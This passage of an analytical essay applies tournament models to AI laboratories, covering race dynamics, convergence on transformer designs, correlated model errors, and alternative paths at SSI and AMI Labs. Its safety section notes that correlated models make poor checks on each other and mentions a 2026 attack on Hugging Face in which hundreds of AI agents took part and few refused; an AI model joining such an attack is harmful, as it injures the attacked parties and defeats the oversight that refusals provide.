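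Anthropic's voluntary delay can fit a model in which every laboratory races, because it may have barely lowered the company's chance of winning the prize. With Gan's numbers, arriving six weeks later than two level rivals would lower a laboratory's chance from 33 to 31 per cent, and a slip of only two or three days would lower it by about a tenth of a percentage point. A laboratory could easily accept that smaller loss for better security or a better reputation, while still racing in every other respect.

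The rivals' response would be better evidence. Tan's model predicts that they will keep racing. In Gan's baseline, they ignore a small slowdown by one laboratory and only partly follow a large one. If one laboratory cut its research to the common rule's 0.06 per cent, the others would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 57 per cent. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a follower also keeps racing while the leader waits, but it slows down once it has caught up if the two are not too far above the safety threshold. A rival that races during Anthropic's delay would therefore fit all three models, and only its behaviour after catching up could distinguish between them.

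## Whether AI developers pursue different research paths

The main research path in AI is to train a large language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good solutions. The tournament models predict that leaders will stay close to this path. Developers that are new or behind have more reason to try a less promising path whose success is less correlated with the leaders' success. Their reason to do so is stronger when the prize is top-heavy, and also when there are doubts about the main path.

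The same theory can predict that developers crowd onto one path or spread across several, depending on how reliable they think the main path is. Suppose five equal laboratories are on the main path, and a sixth can join them or try an independent alternative. By the formula from the battery competition, if the main path has a 50 per cent chance of working, the alternative needs only a 14 per cent chance to be worth choosing. If the main path has a 90 per cent chance, the alternative needs 60 per cent, and at 99 per cent it needs 94 per cent.

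### How similar the models are

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the easiest to compare. According to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, every major frontier open-weight model released in 2025 and 2026 is a mixture-of-experts transformer. A transformer relates each word to earlier words through a mechanism called attention. A mixture of experts saves computation by running only part of the network for each word.

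*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) measured how much code new language models share in the Hugging Face transformers library, a public collection of reference code. The table shows how many new architectures take at least two of their three core blocks from another model.

| Year added | New architectures | Taking at least two core blocks from another model |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 1 (8%) |
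| 2023 | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| 2024 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2025 | 48 | 39 (81%) |
| 2026, to 13 November | 43 | 38 (88%) |

Meta's Llama is the most common source, having supplied blocks for 47 architectures. The attention code of Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, apart from an optional setting that is off by default.

These figures probably exaggerate the trend. Around 2024, programmers began adding new models to the library as edits of older ones, so part of the rise reflects a change in how they write the code. Türkoğlu also warns that shared code doesn't measure influence on design, and that changing two lines can make a large difference in training.

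*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Alibaba, traced attention designs through 59 releases from 14 model families and found that they had diversified rather than converged. Full attention compares each word with every earlier one, so doubling a document's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Some developers reduce this computation by consulting only selected earlier words, and others by keeping a running summary of fixed size.

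Both findings can be right, because developers can share a basic design and still disagree about its parts. If one way of shortening attention works badly on long documents, only the laboratories that use it will suffer, but every laboratory on the main path will fail if transformers trained on text cannot reach the milestone at all.

The leading companies disclose much less about their closed models, so outsiders have to rely partly on what insiders say. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start a rival, Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the success of scaling meant "everyone started to do the same thing", leaving more companies than ideas. He thought that models were nearly identical after pretraining because developers used the same data, and began to differ with reinforcement learning. Sutskever has an interest in describing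 competitors as alike, because his own company promises something different. None of these sources compares how the leading laboratories do reinforcement learning or use AI to automate their own research.

### Shared mistakes

Researchers can also compare closed models by checking whether they make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

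*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. The paper suggests three possible causes: overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures.

How surprising such agreement is depends on the baseline. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and one is so tempting that it accounts for two thirds of all mistakes, while the others account for a sixth each. Two models that erred independently would then choose the same wrong answer half the time, compared with a third of the time if mistakes were spread evenly. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excessive similarity can change drastically with the baseline and with the choice of models and questions.

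In the tournament models, the correlation describes whether laboratories' research succeeds or fails together. Measuring the mistakes that their models share, however accurately, would not measure this correlation, because two laboratories could use quite different methods and still produce models with the same misconceptions if both trained on the same web pages. None of these studies measures the correlation between laboratories' research outcomes. Measuring it would require a record of which approaches each laboratory tried, including abandoned ones, and when each approach succeeded or failed.

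Sutskever told Patel that if the current approach stalls, the result will look very similar at all the companies using it, though they may still earn enormous revenues. In the theory's terms, he expects a high correlation between companies' results on the main path.

### Developers that chose another path

SSI is the best-funded company to announce a different approach. Sutskever mainly criticizes existing models for generalizing much worse than people, who need far fewer examples to learn something new. He doubts that a hundred times more computing power would transform them. He has said only that SSI's alternative concerns generalization.

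A new path usually costs more in the models, but Sutskever argues that it may cost less in AI. A company on the main path needs huge computing resources to stand out, while a new idea needs only enough to show that it works. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current era of AI, ran on two graphics processors, and the experiments in the original transformer paper used at most 64. SSI also has no customers to serve, so it can spend nearly everything on research. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, compared with the $3 billion SSI had raised in total.

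SSI has since sought much more computing power. In July 2026, Nvidia invested in the company and agreed to supply systems that would increase its computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said in Nvidia's announcement that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up" (NVIDIA, 2026). By then, SSI had raised more than $7 billion at a valuation of $32 billion but had not released any notable models or papers, according to *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

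In August, Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) that a first product might be close. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), linked SSI to unconfirmed rumours of a breakthrough in continual learning, where a model keeps learning after its release. These reports are not evidence that the approach works.

A top-heavy prize can make a long shot worth funding, as SSI's $32 billion valuation illustrates. If success would make the company worth $1 trillion and failure would make it worthless, investors who bought in at that valuation would break even with a 3.2 per cent chance of success, ignoring delay and later fundraising. If competitors could copy the breakthrough and take half the value, investors would need a 6.4 per cent chance to break even.

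Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, to build "world models" at a new company, AMI Labs. A world model learns to predict how a situation will develop, such as what will happen if a robot pushes a cup. LeCun considers large language models a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He argues that language alone will never enable AI to deal with the physical world, a view the Chinese site 雷峰网 covered in *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

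AMI Labs has $1.03 billion in funding. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the method's aim but found current models brittle.

Other alternatives stay much closer to the main path. Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) after another, but a diffusion model starts with a rough version of a whole passage and refines it. DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, combines this method with the main network of Google's Gemma 4. According to The Integrated Intelligence's *At the base, the architecture wars are over*, it can produce more than 1,000 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 processor. DiffusionGemma would probably share many of Gemma's successes and failures, since most of the network is the same.

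State-space models, which replace attention with a running summary, have followed a similar course. The summary saves memory, but the model can no longer look up individual earlier words, so many developers combine the two methods. For example, Jamba, a hybrid model described in Tan and colleagues' survey, has about one layer of full attention for every seven state-space layers. These hybrids mostly add variety within the main research path.

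### Chinese open-weight developers

The best-known Chinese models follow the main research path at lower cost. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5 per cent, for each token. In February 2026, Zhipu AI adopted DeepSeek's method of selective attention for GLM-5. If only first place were rewarded, Chinese developers should have been especially willing to leave the main path, because they were behind the American leaders.

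Limited access to advanced chips gives Chinese developers a strong reason to economize, but it can't be the only reason to build such models. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that Trinity Large, a model from the American start-up Arcee AI, uses an even smaller fraction of its parameters at a time, 13 billion of 400 billion. Any developer benefits from getting the same performance for less money. Pursuing efficiency therefore looks more like taking a different position on the main research path than following a separate one.

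A developer that is behind on the main research path may have good reason to stay on it if coming second still pays. Suppose the main path has a 90 per cent chance of working, and a follower can earn a tenth of the top prize by selling a cheaper version of whatever the leader develops. Staying is then worth 9 per cent of the prize on average. On an independent path, the follower would win the whole prize if only that path worked, and half if both did. It should switch only if the independent path had more than about a 16 per cent chance of success. If following earned nothing, any chance above zero would justify switching.

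Open release is a commercial choice more than a research path. A company that is unlikely to have the best model gives up little by making its own free, and may gain users, reputation or customers for its other services. Free models also put pressure on the leaders' prices. Some licences are very permissive and others restrict commercial use (ByteByteGo, *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*), so the developers probably don't all have the same business plan. These motives are plausible, but none of the sources here gives the Chinese developers' own reasons.

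Open release can make other developers' models more alike. AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs* reports that the American company Cognition trained its SWE-2.1 coding model on top of an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A developer that builds on someone else's model saves the cost of pretraining but inherits many of that model's strengths and weaknesses. But open release also makes experiments cheaper, so it could eventually lead to more variety.

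### Why the leaders' methods are similar

The simplest explanation for AI developers following the same research path is that it works best. Türkoğlu cites a 2021 study by Narang and colleagues, who tested many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared implementation and found that most did not improve performance. A 2026 follow-up found the same in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Both studies tested changes to the transformer, so they cannot rule out that a completely different method would work better.

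Scaling is also predictable. Sutskever called it a "very low-risk way of investing your resources", because a company knows that more data and computing power will bring some improvement, whereas research may produce nothing. This fits the prediction that laboratories will crowd onto a path that is almost certain to work.

But the main path's chance of success may depend on the milestone. It may be very likely to produce a slightly better model next year, and much less likely to produce one that learns as efficiently as a person, which Sutskever thought was 5 to 20 years away. Laboratories competing for the next release would then cluster on the main path, while a company aiming only at the distant goal would have more reason to try something else.

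Ideas also spread quickly. Researchers published two attention features, grouped-query attention and QK-norm, in 2023, and Alibaba had adopted the first by 2024 and the second by 2025. Furman told Sweet that the United States and China would each copy the other's discoveries. Sutskever expects that if one company finds a better approach, competitors will know that something different is possible but not how it works, much as outsiders did with the transistor.

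Fast copying makes exploration less profitable, as in the two-path model, but it can also hide exploration that has already happened. If two laboratories try different ideas and then both adopt the one that works, their finished models will look alike. A comparison of released models therefore probably overstates how similar the laboratories' research was.

Hardware may also favour some methods. OpenAI, SSI and Thinking Machines Lab, a newer company that sells customizable AI, all plan to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia has invested in Thinking Machines and announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI (NVIDIA, 2025). A method that runs badly on Nvidia's chips would be at a disadvantage. Tan and colleagues describe a state-space design that does extra calculations at each step, which can use the processor better when moving data is the bottleneck. Still, if SSI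 does have a different method, the same hardware can apparently support more than one path.

Investors who reward benchmark rankings could also push laboratories towards familiar methods that produce quick results. Some investors will fund an alternative before it has a product, as they did with SSI and AMI Labs. But companies on the main path can still attract far more money. Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI is about 14 times the total SSI had raised by July 2026.

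### Why some developers differ

Sincere disagreement explains the best-known departures without tournament theory. LeCun thinks that world models are the better path and that language models will fail. He does not present world models as a less promising path with fewer competitors. Sutskever likewise said SSI was investigating ideas he found promising. AP reported in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that the computer scientist Louis Castricato was in his eighth year of studying language models when he began to feel he was reaching a dead end.

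To show that correlation mattered, a researcher would need to find a developer that chose an alternative because competitors had neglected it, despite thinking it less likely to work. None of these founders has said they did this. Sutskever did describe the same logic in another setting, suggesting that if several AI agents worked on a problem and could see each other's approaches, each would look for one that the others weren't using.

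Investors may favor companies that take different research paths, even if founders don't choose their paths for that reason. A founder who believes in an unusual idea will pursue it regardless, but investors decide how far it gets. Nvidia profits if any of its customers succeeds, so it has reason to support several paths as long as they all use its chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also backs SSI. Owning part of a laggard protects a leader much as copying the laggard's path does in Cabral's model, though nothing shows that this was Alphabet's motive.

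Some companies may take a different research path because they are competing for a different prize. A world model that helps robots handle objects could be valuable even if language models are better at every writing and programming task. Sutskever expects AI companies to specialize, with one strongest in litigation, for example, and others in other areas of the economy. The tournament explanation fits SSI better than companies seeking other prizes, because SSI's stated goal, safe superintelligence, is a prize that companies on the main path also hope to win. But even Sutskever thinks technical approaches will probably converge in the end.

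### Safety on shared and unfamiliar paths

When developers share an approach, one model may be a poor check on another. Suppose a second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong. If it chose at random among three wrong answers, it would repeat 17 per cent of the first model's errors. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, and at that rate the second model would repeat 30 per cent. They also found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models for this reason, especially those from the same company.

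Using models from several companies therefore provides less protection than it seems to. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared failures than the company name. They measured how well two models' answers compressed together, after adjusting for the answers' length and the characters they contained. Answers that follow similar patterns compress better together.

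Among 38 models, pairs whose patterns differed more shared fewer wrong answers. Tieman and Markou also chose groups of five models for their differences. By majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. The effect was modest, and the tests used exam-style questions and did not involve AI agents or real safety monitoring. Tieman and Markou warn that "a population of near-identical agents can fail as one", and cite a 2026 attack on Hugging Face in which hundreds of agents took part and few refused.

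A shared approach may also make safety work easier to reuse. A method for detecting deception in one transformer is more likely to work on another transformer than on a system with a completely different design. None of the sources here measures whether this benefit outweighs the danger of shared failures.

An unfamiliar path could be safer, but secrecy makes this hard to check. In their joint announcement, SSI and Nvidia describe SSI's research as a route to "robustly aligned" AI and say Nvidia had rare access to it before investing. But Nvidia is now an investor and supplier, and SSI has not published results that independent researchers could examine.

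Sutskever sees arguments for and against working in private. A company that sells nothing can avoid some of the difficult trade-offs that commercial competition forces on its rivals. But people may not understand what powerful AI can do until they see it, and a company that releases nothing until it has superintelligence gives them no time to prepare. He told Patel that SSI might release something earlier than planned, partly for this reason.
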